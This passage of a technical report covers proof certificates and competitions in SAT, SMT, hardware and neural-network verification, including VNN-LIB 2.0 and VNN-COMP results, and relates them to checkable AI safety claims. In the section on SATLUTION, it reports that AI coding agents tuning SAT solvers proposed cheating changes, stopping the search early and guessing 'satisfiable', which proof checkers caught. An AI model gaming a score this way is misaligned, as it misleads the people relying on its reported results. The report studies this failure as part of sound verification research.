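d 1 0
0
```

By the definition, the second line deletes the clause "a", which leaves only the original four clauses. Unit propagation can't start from those, so the proof is invalid. A checker that ignores the deletion still has "a", so it finds the contradiction and accepts the proof.

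Rebola-Pardo and Cruz-Filipe, in *Complete and Efficient DRAT Proof Checking*, measured how often the two rules disagree on real proofs. They built a checker that can follow either rule and ran it on 44 proofs, from four solvers on 11 problems each. The rules agreed on 18 proofs, and the strict one rejected the other 26. None of those 26 contained a RAT step, and none came from CaDiCaL, which has its own code for writing proofs. Rebola-Pardo and Cruz-Filipe suspect that the disagreements come from proof-writing code that many solvers took from an older solver, MiniSat.

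The consequences were mild, because a formula is unsatisfiable whenever the usual checkers accept a proof that it is. But in practice, a valid DRAT proof was whatever DRAT-trim accepted. A format for AI safety claims could easily end up the same way, with the behavior of the most popular program determining what a file means, and no theorem would guarantee that the difference was harmless.

There was also the possibility of ordinary bugs. Fast checkers need many of the same data structures as fast solvers, so they are fairly complex programs, and Fleury mentions that bugs did turn up in an unverified one. Researchers therefore wrote formally verified checkers, for which they have a machine-checked proof that the program accepts a certificate only if the formula is unsatisfiable. To keep these programs simple and reasonably fast, they designed formats with hints. In one of them, LRAT, the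 proof above looks like this:

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line means that clause 5 is "a" and follows from clauses 1 and 2, in that order. The second means that clause 6 is the empty clause and follows from clauses 5, 3 and 4. With these hints, the checker no longer has to search for the next clause to use. An unverified program can supply the hints, because a bad hint can't make the checker accept a false proof, though it can make it reject a correct one. Fleury, Florian Pollitt and Armin Biere have extended CaDiCaL to write the hints directly, without loss of performance.

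### What certificates cost in hardware verification

A hardware model checker determines whether a circuit can ever reach a bad state. If it can, the certificate is a trace, a sequence of steps that leads there, and a separate program checks the trace by simulating it. If it can't, the certificate usually rests on an invariant, a property that holds at the start, holds after each step if it held before, and rules out the bad states.

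A counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 2 each time never reaches 7, the bad state in this example. "The counter is not 7" is always true, but it isn't enough for a proof, because it would also hold at 5, and the next value would be 7. "The counter is even" is enough, because adding 2 to an even number gives another even number and 7 is odd. In the format that the Hardware Model Checking Competition uses, the model checker writes such a property into a second circuit called a witness circuit. A separate checker then turns the conditions on that circuit into five questions for a SAT solver and one simpler test.

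In 2024 the organisers required certificates for every answer. Froleyks and colleagues, who include several of the organisers, report that nine model checkers took part, up from three in the previous edition. The winner, ric3, solved 248 of the 319 problems, and checking all its certificates added 34% to its running time. The overhead for the other eight tools ranged from 2% to 66%. The witness circuits averaged 1.74 times the size of the originals.

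The rule excluded abc, which had dominated this part of the competition since 2008 but doesn't produce certificates. So Froleyks and colleagues compared the 2020 version of abc with ric3 on the 2020 competition's hardware, allowing an hour for each problem. In the "checked" column, the hour also included checking the certificate.

| Problem set | ric3, checked | ric3, unchecked | abc |
|---|---|---|---|
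| 2020 (324 problems) | 296 | 297 | 261 |
| 2024 (319 problems) | 242 | 243 | 227 |

With checking, ric3 solved one fewer problem in each set. Its lead over abc is less informative, because abc's version was four years older and ric3 may have had better algorithms. Still, the result suggests that a tool can be competitive without giving up certificates.

The checks also found that 44 of the competition's 1,536 certificates were invalid. One tool, supercar, produced 20 of these. All 20 were supposed traces to a bad state, and 8 were for circuits that other tools had proved safe. The number would have been higher if the organisers had not fuzzed the model checkers before the competition, when every one of them initially produced some invalid certificates.

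A year later the organisers entered a version of abc outside the ranking. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) lists it as solving 255 of 330 problems, the joint third-highest count, but only 80 of its answers had valid certificates, so the other 175 did not count under the rules.

### Software and SMT

The hardware competition grew out of an argument in 2006. Daniel Kröning and Armin Biere wanted to begin with circuits, because circuits have simple, clear semantics. Dirk Beyer preferred C programs, whose exact meaning is much harder to define. The first software verification competition, SV-COMP, took place in 2012.

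SV-COMP also has certificates, called witnesses, but they give weaker assurance. A correctness witness typically lists invariants of the program, and a violation witness describes a way to reach the error. The programs that check them, called validators, are often verification tools themselves. SV-COMP allows a validator 15 minutes of processor time on a correctness witness, as much as the verifier had for the original problem (Beyer and Strejček, 2025, *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation*). A validator may confirm the witness, refute it or fail to decide, and one confirmation is enough for the result to count. The organisers don't require correctness witnesses for some kinds of problem, including memory safety, termination and all the Java programs, because the formats don't yet support them.

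SMT solver developers have worked on proofs for years without settling on a common format. Froleyks and colleagues note that SMT-COMP has yet to adopt a universal standard for certificates, so it can still penalize a wrong answer only if somebody knows the right one. Haniel Barbosa, who works on the SMT solver cvc5, told the 2025 seminar that such solvers run about 30 procedures, each as hard as SAT solving. A proof format needs rules for all of them. Bjørner and colleagues warn that the resulting systems are so complex that it is hard even to tell whether the rules are consistent, and a checker for inconsistent rules could accept a proof of anything.

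Fleury and others have been developing a shared proof language called Alethe, which the solvers veriT and cvc5 both use. By June 2025, according to Andrew Reynolds, another cvc5 developer, cvc5 could produce proofs for an external checker, Ethos, across all its mainstream features. Ethos has around 10,000 lines of code, and the proof rules take up another 6,500. That is far less than a full solver but too long to read in an afternoon. But Erika Ábrahám told the seminar that a solution still seemed completely out of reach for some kinds of arithmetic that involve multiplying real numbers.

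VeriPB, a general-purpose proof format, instead represents a wide range of problems as inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1. The clause "a or b" becomes a + b ≥ 1, and "a or not b" becomes a + (1 − b) ≥ 1. Adding the two gives 2a + 1 ≥ 2, so a is at least 1/2 and must be 1, since it is a whole number. The other two clauses from the earlier example give a ≤ 1/2 in the same way, so a must also be 0, which is a contradiction. Solvers for scheduling, graph and optimisation problems can write proofs in this format, and there is a formally verified checker for it. Ciaran McCreesh, who works on VeriPB, told the seminar that it can certify reasoning about graphs even though it has no built-in representation of them.

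The remaining obstacle is partly commercial. McCreesh argued on the panel that it should not be "socially acceptable" to claim a faster solver without proof output. Ambros Gleixner, who works on optimisation software, replied from the vendors' side that customers want good solutions quickly and are unaware of any problem, so vendors have no economic reason to provide proofs. Gleixner considers it an open research question whether vendors could provide proofs without revealing how their solvers work. AI developers have similar secrets to protect, and their customers may not ask for proofs either.

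### Proofs that AI systems write

The same arrangement works when an AI system writes the proof, as AI systems did for some long mathematical proofs in 2026. Lean, for example, is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. A small core called the kernel checks every step and rejects any invalid one, so readers don't have to know whether the AI system was careful, or even whether it was trying to deceive them.

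People still have to read the statement of the theorem, because no checker can determine whether it is the one they wanted. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every integer x greater than 2 and less than 3 is both even and odd. No such integer exists, so any claim about all of them is true. A mistake in a definition can have the same effect and be much harder to spot. Fermat's Last Theorem is fairly safe, since it takes one line to state and uses only whole numbers. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on a long series of definitions, and somebody has to check each of them against what mathematicians mean.

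SAT proofs have the same limit. A proof certifies that the formula in the file is unsatisfiable, but not that the formula describes the circuit an engineer is about to manufacture. If the formula leaves out part of the circuit, the chip may be faulty even though the proof is valid.

"This AI system is safe" has no agreed formal statement, so anyone who wants a proof has to choose a narrower claim. The claim might be that a neural network's output stays within given bounds for a given set of inputs, or that a developer ran a particular evaluation, which cryptography may be able to confirm. A checker could then verify that claim, but people would still have to judge how much it shows about safety.

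## Did solvers improve in general, or only on the shared benchmarks?

A certificate can show that a solver's answer is right, but not that solvers are improving from year to year at the work people need them for. The usual evidence for improvement is competition results, but competition problems become public, so developers can tune their solvers to them. The evidence so far suggests that SAT solvers did get much better at solving single problems, including ones their developers had never seen. But many of the more recent gains disappear when another program calls the solver repeatedly, as most applications do.

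Researchers have disagreed for years about whether solvers improved in general. Joao Marques-Silva in 2019 and Karem Sakallah in 2023 each argued that SAT solving had seen no major performance breakthrough for nearly two decades. The two wrote Grasp, the 1990s solver that introduced clause learning.

### Thirty years of winners on the same machines

To answer this question, *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) collected 24 solvers from 1992 to 2022, most of them competition winners. Some of the solvers' developers had to search their old computers for the code. The 1992 winner, Boehm1, couldn't read DIMACS files, so the researchers fixed its parser.

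They then ran every solver on the problem sets of six competitions (2002, 2011 and each year from 2019 to 2022), 2,000 problems in all, using the same type of machine and allowing 5,000 seconds per problem. On every set, newer solvers solved more problems than older ones, with minor exceptions. The 2011 set shows the same progress, which counts against an earlier suggestion by Laurent Simon, a co-author of the solver Glucose, that recent competitions select problems in a way that favours newer solvers. Gains were small in most years but large around 2006, when solvers began to simplify the formula before searching, and again in 2016 or 2019, depending on the problem set.

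Biere and colleagues name two threats to this result. All four have competed in the SAT Competition or helped to run it, so they have an interest in showing that it works. Developers also test new techniques on past competition problems, which gives a 2022 solver an advantage on the 2019 set that a 2018 solver didn't have. Biere and colleagues respond that nobody is likely to have tuned a 2022 solver to problems from 2002.

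The 2022 set is probably better evidence, since most of its problems were new to every solver in the museum, and the newer solvers still came out ahead. The results also show a faint sign of overfitting. The 2022 winner, an extension of the 2021 winner, beats its predecessor on the 2021 problems, which its developers had, but is just behind it in the museum's plot for the 2022 problems, which they didn't have. The gap is so small that it may be noise.

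In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tried to separate the effect of better solvers from that of faster computers. They ran three old and three newer solvers on a Pentium III from 1999 and on a machine from 2019, using 200 problems and allowing 15 minutes for each.

| Solver | Solved on the 1999 machine | Solved on the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
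| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSAT (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The newer solvers averaged 94 problems on the old machine, and the old solvers averaged 80 on the new one. The two teams tie at 124 if a problem counts as solved when any of a team's three solvers solves it. The paper concludes that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware. MapleSAT, which had won the 2019 competition, was the best solver on the new machine but the worst of the newer three on the old one. The paper suggests strong tuning to modern hardware as one possible explanation.

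Nobody checked the solvers' answers, which is a serious flaw in the experiment. Biere and colleagues, who call the experiment "bogus", found that zChaff and Grasp both report one unsatisfiable problem as satisfiable, zChaff within a tenth of a second. Correcting such errors would make the newer solvers look considerably better. But the 200 problems came from competitions in 2009 and 2012, and developers had often used that collection for tuning, so some of the newer solvers' lead may come from that tuning. The time leap experiment is therefore weak evidence for or against overfitting.

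### The same solvers inside other programs

In *Assessing Progress in SAT Solvers Through the Lens of Incremental SAT* (2021), Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested solvers on incremental SAT, which the museum did not. One of the three was a known sceptic, but Kochemazov had co-written the 2019 winner and so had a stake in finding that solvers had improved.

They first confirmed the progress on competition problems, using 1,550 from the main tracks of 2017 to 2020. MiniSat 2.2 (2008) solved 603, Glucose 3 (2013) solved 666, the 2016 winner solved 813 and the 2020 runner-up solved 980. The 2020 solver seems to have needed one new technique, local search, for at least 80 of the problems it solved. Local search starts from a complete guess and keeps flipping variables to satisfy more clauses, so it can find a solution but can't show that none exists. On unsatisfiable problems, the 2020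 solver managed 395, compared with 412 for the 2019 winner.

Kochemazov and colleagues tested incremental use, in which a solver answers a series of related questions. They adapted the 2020 solver to work this way and added switches for five recent techniques, so they could recreate the solver generations from 2016 onwards. They put each version into three tools. RC2 and LSU solve MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible when no assignment satisfies them all. MUSx takes an unsatisfiable formula and removes clauses until removing any more would make it satisfiable. The table shows how many problems each tool solved, with a limit of one hour per problem. RC2 appears twice because it has two standard configurations.

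| Tool | With MiniSat 2.2 (2008) | With Glucose 3 (2013) | With all five new techniques (2020) | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC2-A | 779 | 790 | 741 | 792 (2016 version) |
| RC2-B | 768 | 826 | 695 | 826 (Glucose 3) |
| LSU | 312 | 317 | 312 | 327 (2019 version) |
| MUSx | 890 | 933 | 893 | 934 (2019 version) |

With everything switched on, the solver did worse than Glucose 3 in every row. It beat the 2008 solver only once, by three problems. This helps explain why most entrants to the MaxSAT competitions were still using MiniSat, Glucose or another solver from 2015 or earlier.

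The result has some weaknesses. Kochemazov and colleagues had to add the incremental mode to a solver that its developers had built to run once per problem, and a solver designed for repeated calls might have kept more of the gains. RC2 is Ignatiev and Marques-Silva's own tool and normally runs with Glucose 3, so its settings may suit that solver. Local search did help in at least one incremental application. In a separate test on the 2020 competition's incremental problems, the full 2020 version solved 43 of 50 longest-path problems, while the 2019 version solved 34.

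A later counterexample comes from finding the backbone of a formula, which is the set of variables that have the same value in every solution. A program can find it by using a SAT solver to test one variable after another, and Biere and colleagues report that CaDiCaL beats MiniSat by a large margin at this. Kochemazov and colleagues had earlier tried 50 backbone problems, of which MiniSat solved 48 and CaDiCaL 45. They complain that most problems in that track were too simple, which may be why CaDiCaL showed no such lead in their test.

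Bruno Dutertre, the co-author of Yices, ran 2019 SAT solvers on bit-vector problems from SMT. According to Biere and colleagues, the newer solvers outperformed MiniSat on these problems, but their order differed from the competition ranking. The second-best solver in one ranking was seventh in the other. Someone using the competition results to choose a SAT solver for a bit-vector tool could easily have picked the wrong one.

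The museum and the incremental study don't contradict each other. The museum changed the problems but kept the competition's rules, with one formula per file, one answer and a limit of 5,000 seconds. The incremental study, by Kochemazov and colleagues, changed how problems were posed, and most of the recent gains disappeared. Solvers seem to have overfitted more to the competition's rules than to its problems. The file format may have contributed, since a DIMACS file holds one formula and can't include follow-up queries. Kissat, which won in 2020, had no incremental mode.

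### What the SMT-COMP organisers saw going wrong

The rerun of SMT-COMP winners described earlier used only problems from the public library, so it can't show whether SMT solvers improved in general. Barrett and colleagues, who ran both the competition and the rerun, write that developers adjust their solvers' parameters according to results on the library. If the library isn't representative, they warn, solvers "could end up being optimized in the wrong direction".

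Another harm is that the scoring rewards solving hard problems more than solving easy ones quickly. The organisers estimate that if the best solver needs 60 seconds for a problem, any other solver can usually do it in under 15 minutes. With a time limit of about that length, nearly every entrant solves the easy and medium problems, and the winner is whichever solves the most hard ones. A developer may therefore add a preprocessing step that takes a second per problem and helps the solver solve a few more hard ones. For a verification tool that sends thousands of simple queries to its solver, the same step could add an hour.

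Developers also neglect features that earn no points, and Barrett and colleagues mention a convenient programming interface, incremental use, and the ability to output proofs and models (the satisfying values). They add that developers stopped entering some strong solvers after a win, perhaps because adjusting a solver to the competition's problems often took significant effort, or because a bad result could damage the solver's reputation. Newcomers had to compete with highly optimised programs whose low-level details were often secret or poorly documented, which is partly why the organisers feared that researchers were dropping promising techniques too early.

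Competitions can fix some of this by scoring more things. SMT-COMP 2026 included tracks for incremental use, for checking the models that solvers output, and for unsat cores (subsets of a formula that are already contradictory). But each new track makes more work for the organisers, and developers can tune their solvers to it too.

### Remedies and their limits

The most direct protection against tuning is to use problems that nobody has seen. For the 2026 SAT Competition, every team in the main track had to submit 20 new ones, according to SAT Competition's *Benchmarks* page. At least 10 of these had to take MiniSat more than a minute to solve and the team's own solver no more than an hour. This rule keeps out trivial and hopeless problems, but it also gives teams a reason to submit the kind of problem that their solver is good at.

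The organisers limit that by capping each participant's share at 20 of the 400 problems, according to *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025). But the winner solved only 6 more problems than the runner-up (327 against 321), so 20 problems that favour one solver could still decide a close contest. Participants submitted 184 of the problems that year and another 116 in earlier years that no competition had used. The last 100 came from the competition's Anniversary track, so developers had probably seen them.

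A new file can also come from a familiar source. In automated planning, where programs work out sequences of actions, the organisers try to invent whole new domains for each competition. Malte Helmert told a seminar for competition organisers in October 2025 that a domain is "burned" once it is public, because the main difficulty is adapting to an unfamiliar one. The SAT rule is weaker because it requires only unseen problems, which could still come from a well-known generator of scheduling puzzles.

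SMT-COMP could not keep any problems secret in its early years, because some of the organisers were competing. It relied on disguising them and on chance. Before each run, a program called a scrambler renamed the variables and reordered the parts of "and" and "or" formulas, so "x > 2 and x < 3" might become "v7 < 3 and v7 > 2". This stopped a solver from recognising a file by its text and printing a stored answer. But scrambling doesn't change a problem's structure, so parameters that suit a family of problems still suit it. It also adds noise, because SAT solvers can be quite sensitive to the order of a formula's parts.

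The organisers chose the competition's problems at random, using a published program. The program needed a seed, a number that determines all its random choices, so whoever picked the seed could have picked the problems. To prevent this, each entrant contributed an integer, and the organisers combined these with the opening value of a stock index in the week of the competition. Nobody could predict the seed, and anyone could rerun the selection to check it. This method guards against organisers favouring their own solvers, but it does much less to prevent overfitting, since a developer could still tune a solver to the whole public library.

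The library also contains large families of similar problems. Many consist of one problem with different parameters, so a solver that happens to do well on one member will often do well on hundreds. From the early years, the selection program limited the share of such families, and later organisers also weighted the scores. Both methods depend on someone deciding what counts as a family, which in practice is a directory in the library. Neither can compensate for kinds of problem that nobody has submitted.

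*Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning*, the report by Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues on the October seminar, notes that problem sets often come from a few contributors, or from areas where current tools already do well. A different mix of problems can change how solvers rank. The participants agreed that no universal method guarantees a fair and robust competition, and several of their proposals would give people more credit for contributing problems.

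### Solvers that AI agents tuned

Tuning a solver used to take experts months. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system that hands much of that work to AI agents. It started from five solvers in the 2024 SAT Competition. In each cycle, one Claude model planned changes and another edited the code. The system then checked the new solver for errors and ran it on all 400 problems from that competition. After 70 cycles, which took about 90,000 processor hours and cost under $20,000 in total, the best version beat the 2024 and 2025 winners on those 400 problems.

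That result alone would not show that the solvers improved in general. The agents saw their scores on the 2024 problems after every cycle and kept the changes that raised them. Some of those changes make a solver better overall, while others suit only a few of the 400 problems, for example by changing the order of guesses so that it happens to reach a solution early. Both kinds raise the 2024 score, but only the first should help on problems that weren't used to select the changes.

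Yu and colleagues therefore also ran their solvers on the 2025 problems, which the agents had never used. The top three solved 347, 345 and 344 of the 400. The official winner and runner-up solved 334 and 331 on the same machines, slightly more than in the competition because the hardware was different. So most of the improvement was probably real. The lead of 13 may be slightly inflated if the researchers picked their top three by 2025 results. SATLUTION also didn't enter the competition, so its solvers never ran under the organisers' control. The 2025 problems are posed in the same way as the 2024 ones, so the comparison can't show whether the gains would hold in incremental use.

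The agents also needed supervision. They did poorly when fully automated, and in later stages the researchers directed the overall strategy. In an early trial of 20 cycles without a starting set of rules, 7 cycles failed and 8 produced much worse solvers. Some of the agents' ideas amounted to cheating, such as stopping the search early and guessing "satisfiable". Without certificates, this could have passed for a real speedup. The system caught it by checking every solution and running every proof of unsatisfiability through a DRAT checker.

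The agents chose what to work on based on the score they saw. At first the score was mainly the number of problems solved, and they concentrated on unsatisfiable ones. After cycle 33, the researchers added the competition's own measure, PAR-2, which is the average running time with each unsolved problem counted as twice the time limit. The agents then shifted to satisfiable problems, where improvements affected the score slightly more. The human-made winner of 2025 had a similar imbalance, solving 10 more satisfiable problems than the runner-up but 4 fewer unsatisfiable ones in the official results.

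Results on more varied problems have been less impressive. Sun and co-authors built AutoSAT, a system in which language models rewrite a solver's heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide its search. AutoSAT outperformed MiniSat on 12 of 19 datasets but outperformed Kissat on only 4.

For 2026, the organisers created separate categories in each track for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, under the same limits as other solvers, according to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* page. Main-track entrants of either kind therefore had to supply certificates for all their answers. It is unclear how the AI-generated solvers did. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), an account by a research group whose solver won the parallel track, doesn't mention any. It names the main-track winner as satsuma-iter+kissat, which solved 276 problems with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. The 2025 winner solved 327 under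 the same limit, but on a different set of problems, so the drop probably reflects harder problems rather than worse solvers.

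## Can safety properties of neural networks be written in a standard format?

Some safety properties can be written in VNN-LIB, a common format for researchers who verify neural networks by proving facts about a network's output for every input in some range. VNN-LIB is the closest thing in AI to SMT-LIB, which it deliberately resembles. Clark Barrett, a co-author of the SMT-LIB standard, opened the field's mailing list, *vnn-list*, in April 2019, and the first yearly competition, VNN-COMP, took place in 2020. In *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) cite TPTP and SMT-LIB as libraries that contributed substantially to progress in their fields, and hope for the same in neural network verification.

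The format works well for stating limits on the numerical inputs and outputs of a fairly small network. It can't yet express a claim such as "this chatbot does not help with weapons".

### A query and its network

A VNN-LIB query sets limits on a neural network's inputs and describes a forbidden output. The network itself is stored in a separate file, in a format called ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange). An ONNX file lists a network's operations and weights, so that developers can train the network with one program and run it with another. A verifier, which is a solver for such queries, looks for an input within the limits that produces the forbidden output.

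Take a network with two inputs, x0 and x1, and the output y = max(0, x0 − x1). (Researchers call the function max(0, s) a ReLU, and large networks contain many thousands of them.) Someone wants to know whether y can exceed 1.5 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. In VNN-LIB 2.0, after a line with the version number, the query is:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
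(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.5))
```

The answer is "unsatisfiable", because x0 − x1 is at most 1 − 0 = 1. If the last line instead required y to be above 0.5, the verifier could return "satisfiable" with x0 = 0.9 and x1 = 0.1, which give y = 0.8. This input is a counterexample to the claim that y never exceeds 0.5.

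The network has its own file partly because of its size. Daggitt (2026), who works on the standard, warns that merely writing a network inside a proof assistant may crash the proof assistant, since even small networks have tens of millions of parameters. A separate file also lets the verifier check the same file the developer deploys.

### Four faults in version 1.0

Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, find four faults in the version that VNN-COMP had used until then.

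VNN-LIB originally had no formal syntax, so verifier developers implemented incompatible variants. Even the 2023 description by Demarchi and colleagues allowed two ways to refer to an entry in a table of inputs, either by its row and column or by its position in a single list of all the entries.

Version 1.0 also assumed a single network with one input and one output, although each could be a large array. To check a property that the format couldn't express, people had to modify the network first, so the verifier's proof applied to the modified network rather than the one deployed. For a VNN-COMP problem set on power grids, the proposers built the physical constraints into the network because the format had no sines or cosines. For another on steering an aircraft along a taxiway, they added a connection that copies the inputs to the output so that the query could compare the two.

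The format had no numeric types either, so a writer couldn't specify whether the verifier should treat the network's numbers as exact or as the rounded numbers that computers use.

Finally, version 1.0 had no formal semantics. Demarchi and colleagues describe the limits on the output as a safe zone the network should stay inside, whereas VNN-COMP treats them as describing a counterexample. Suppose a file for the small network above has "y ≤ 1" as its only line about the output. The network is safe on the first reading, since y never exceeds 1, but unsafe on the second, since many inputs give a y of at most 1.

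### Version 2.0 and the missing definition of ONNX

Daggitt asked the mailing list for comments on version 2.0 in July 2025 and announced its release that December. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and a type for every input and output, and a query can involve several networks. For example, a query can declare two copies of the same network, give them the same x1, give the second copy a larger x0 and ask whether the second copy's output can be smaller than the first's. For the small network the answer is "unsatisfiable", so raising x0 never lowers y. A query can also compare a network with a retrained or compressed version of itself.

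The semantics were harder to standardize, because a query's meaning depends on the meaning of the ONNX file. ONNX has no formal semantics and keeps changing. By 2023 its developers had published 18 sets of operators, with 149 additions and 217 updates, according to *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023).

Roy and colleagues deal with this by introducing a "network theory", a list of everything a model format has to define before a query has a meaning. This includes the types of number, the function that each model computes, and how comparison and arithmetic work for each type. VNN-LIB defines the rest in terms of these. For the small network, the network theory would supply the function f and the meaning of ">" for 32-bit numbers. VNN-LIB then defines the query as satisfiable if some pair of inputs makes all five assertions true when Y = f(X). A new release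 of ONNX requires a new network theory but not a new VNN-LIB. Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a proof assistant, which checks that its parts fit together, whereas SMT-LIB went 22 years without anything comparable.

This is a neat solution, but it doesn't define ONNX itself. SMT-LIB never had this problem because an SMT-LIB file contains the entire formula, so when people disagreed about bit-vector division, the maintainers could settle the matter in their own standard. VNN-LIB's maintainers can't settle disagreements about ONNX this way because they don't control it. A working group formed in 2024 to define the semantics of a subset of ONNX for safety-related uses, but as of 2026 it had not announced a release date. Aircraft software is one area that could use the result. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) describes its models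 in ONNX and leaves it to that group to refine the operators' semantics.

A VNN-LIB query deliberately doesn't name the ONNX file it is about, so that it still works if a developer exports the network again with different internal names. The same query can be used with any network whose inputs and outputs have the right shape, so a record of a proof would have to identify the exact network file. It would also have to give the versions of ONNX and VNN-LIB, which Roy and colleagues say people sometimes omit.

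### When a proved property fails on a computer

Many verifiers treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, but computers run it in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results to a fixed number of digits. A property proved for the exact function can therefore be false when the network runs on a computer.

Suppose a network adds 2^53 (about 9 quadrillion) to its input x and then subtracts it. Over the real numbers, the output y equals x, so a query that limits x to between 0.9 and 1 and asks for y below 0.5 is unsatisfiable. But the common 64-bit format can't represent 2^53 + 1, so the computer rounds the sum to 2^53 and the subtraction leaves 0, which makes every input in the range a counterexample. This arithmetic comes from *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), which also stresses that the result depends on the order of operations. A program that cancelled the two constants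 before adding x would get the right answer.

Verifiers can also be wrong about ordinary networks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) took a network that someone else had already trained and found inputs that contradicted robustness results from a verifier. They also showed how to construct a network that makes another kind of verifier give wrong results. Someone who wanted a certificate for an unsafe network could presumably do the same.

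In VNN-LIB 2.0, the declared number type determines whether the verifier must account for rounding. It must if the writer declares the inputs and outputs as float32. If the writer declares them as "real", the verifier may ignore rounding, and the writer accepts that the result may be wrong on a computer. Roy and colleagues allow this because excluding the many verifiers that work with real numbers would be equally undesirable.

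Another option is to verify the program code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) does this for networks written in plain C. Its 912 problems use the format of SV-COMP, the software verification competition. Its largest networks have 170,000 parameters, far fewer than the largest in VNN-COMP.

### VNN-COMP in 2025

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 8 teams entered and one withdrew. The regular track had 16 benchmarks and the extended track had 9, where a benchmark is a set of related queries, often about one network. A benchmark could enter the regular track only if at least half of the teams voted for it.

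A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scored nothing. Answering therefore raises a verifier's expected score only if its chance of being wrong is below 6.25%, compared with a threshold of 20% in SMT-COMP's overall ranking. The organisers then scaled the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark got 100, which made the maximum total in the regular track 1,600.

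When two tools gave different results, the one that reported "satisfiable" had to supply a counterexample. The organisers ran it through ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running ONNX files, and checked whether the output broke the property. They found that rounding could make the same counterexample break a property on one machine but not on another. So they published two sets of results, one with an exact check and one that accepted counterexamples within a millionth of breaking the property.

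| Tool | Score (exact check) | Queries solved (exact check) | Wrong answers (exact check) | Wrong answers (with tolerance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |

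SobolBox has the most wrong answers because it tries many inputs, looks for the extreme outputs and answers "unsatisfiable" if none of them is bad. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The tolerance also put nnenum in fifth place instead of NNV.

NNV's 19 answers may not have been wrong, though, because a tolerance can allow counterexamples to a property that is true. In the small network, y can never exceed 1. With a tolerance of a millionth, the input x0 = 1, x1 = 0 would still count as a counterexample to "y never exceeds 1", since y = 1 is close enough. A verifier that had correctly proved the property would then lose 150 points.

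### VNN-COMP in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the organisers' compromise for the next edition. The counterexample's input has to satisfy the query exactly. If the output does too, the answer is correct and any tool that answered "unsatisfiable" is wrong. If the output is off by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but tools that answered "unsatisfiable" lose none, so two contradictory answers can both earn 10 points.

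The organisers ran every check with version 1.26.0 of ONNX Runtime. They concede that this makes results reproducible but doesn't settle borderline cases independently of the software. In practice, the network's output is defined by what that program computes, much as a DRAT proof counted as valid if DRAT-trim accepted it.

Eleven teams entered 13 tools. α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344.0 points out of a possible 2,400 and one wrong answer. A new tool, Vibecheck, came second with 2,278.6 points and no wrong answers. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, write it over two months. PyRAT came third with 1,813.6. Agate, also new, scored zero after a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples, which accounts for most of its 955 wrong answers. Checking counterexamples proved useful here because nobody had to work out whether Agate's answers were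 right.

All 24 benchmarks in the regular track came in both versions of VNN-LIB, and four in the extended track came only in version 2.0. The tools could read most of the new files and used the old versions of the rest. The organisers want to move entirely to version 2.0 next year. As with SMT-LIB, a competition seems to have sped up adoption, though here the developers of the main tools were already taking part.

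SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, first searches for a counterexample and then tries one quick method of proof. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. The advanced verifiers are therefore better mainly at proving that no bad input exists, which is what a safety claim needs.

The networks in these benchmarks are still small. The collision-avoidance networks have about 13,000 parameters each, and the image classifiers mostly have a few million. The largest classifier, VGGNet-16, has 138 million, but its benchmark has only 18 queries. Some language models have a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGGNet-16. They are also transformers, a type of network that is harder to verify. One transformer benchmark uses networks cut down to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters.

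The competition may also encourage overfitting. Teams choose settings for each benchmark, and the winning team proposed seven of the benchmarks itself. For several of these, however, the team removed queries that its own basic method could easily solve, which worked against it. In both years, the organisers' ideas for the future included less tuning and benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

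### Certificates for verifiers

As with SAT solvers, only an "unsatisfiable" answer needs a proof. For the small network, three inequalities are enough:

- y ≤ (x0 − x1 + 1)/2
- x0 ≤ 1
- x1 ≥ 0

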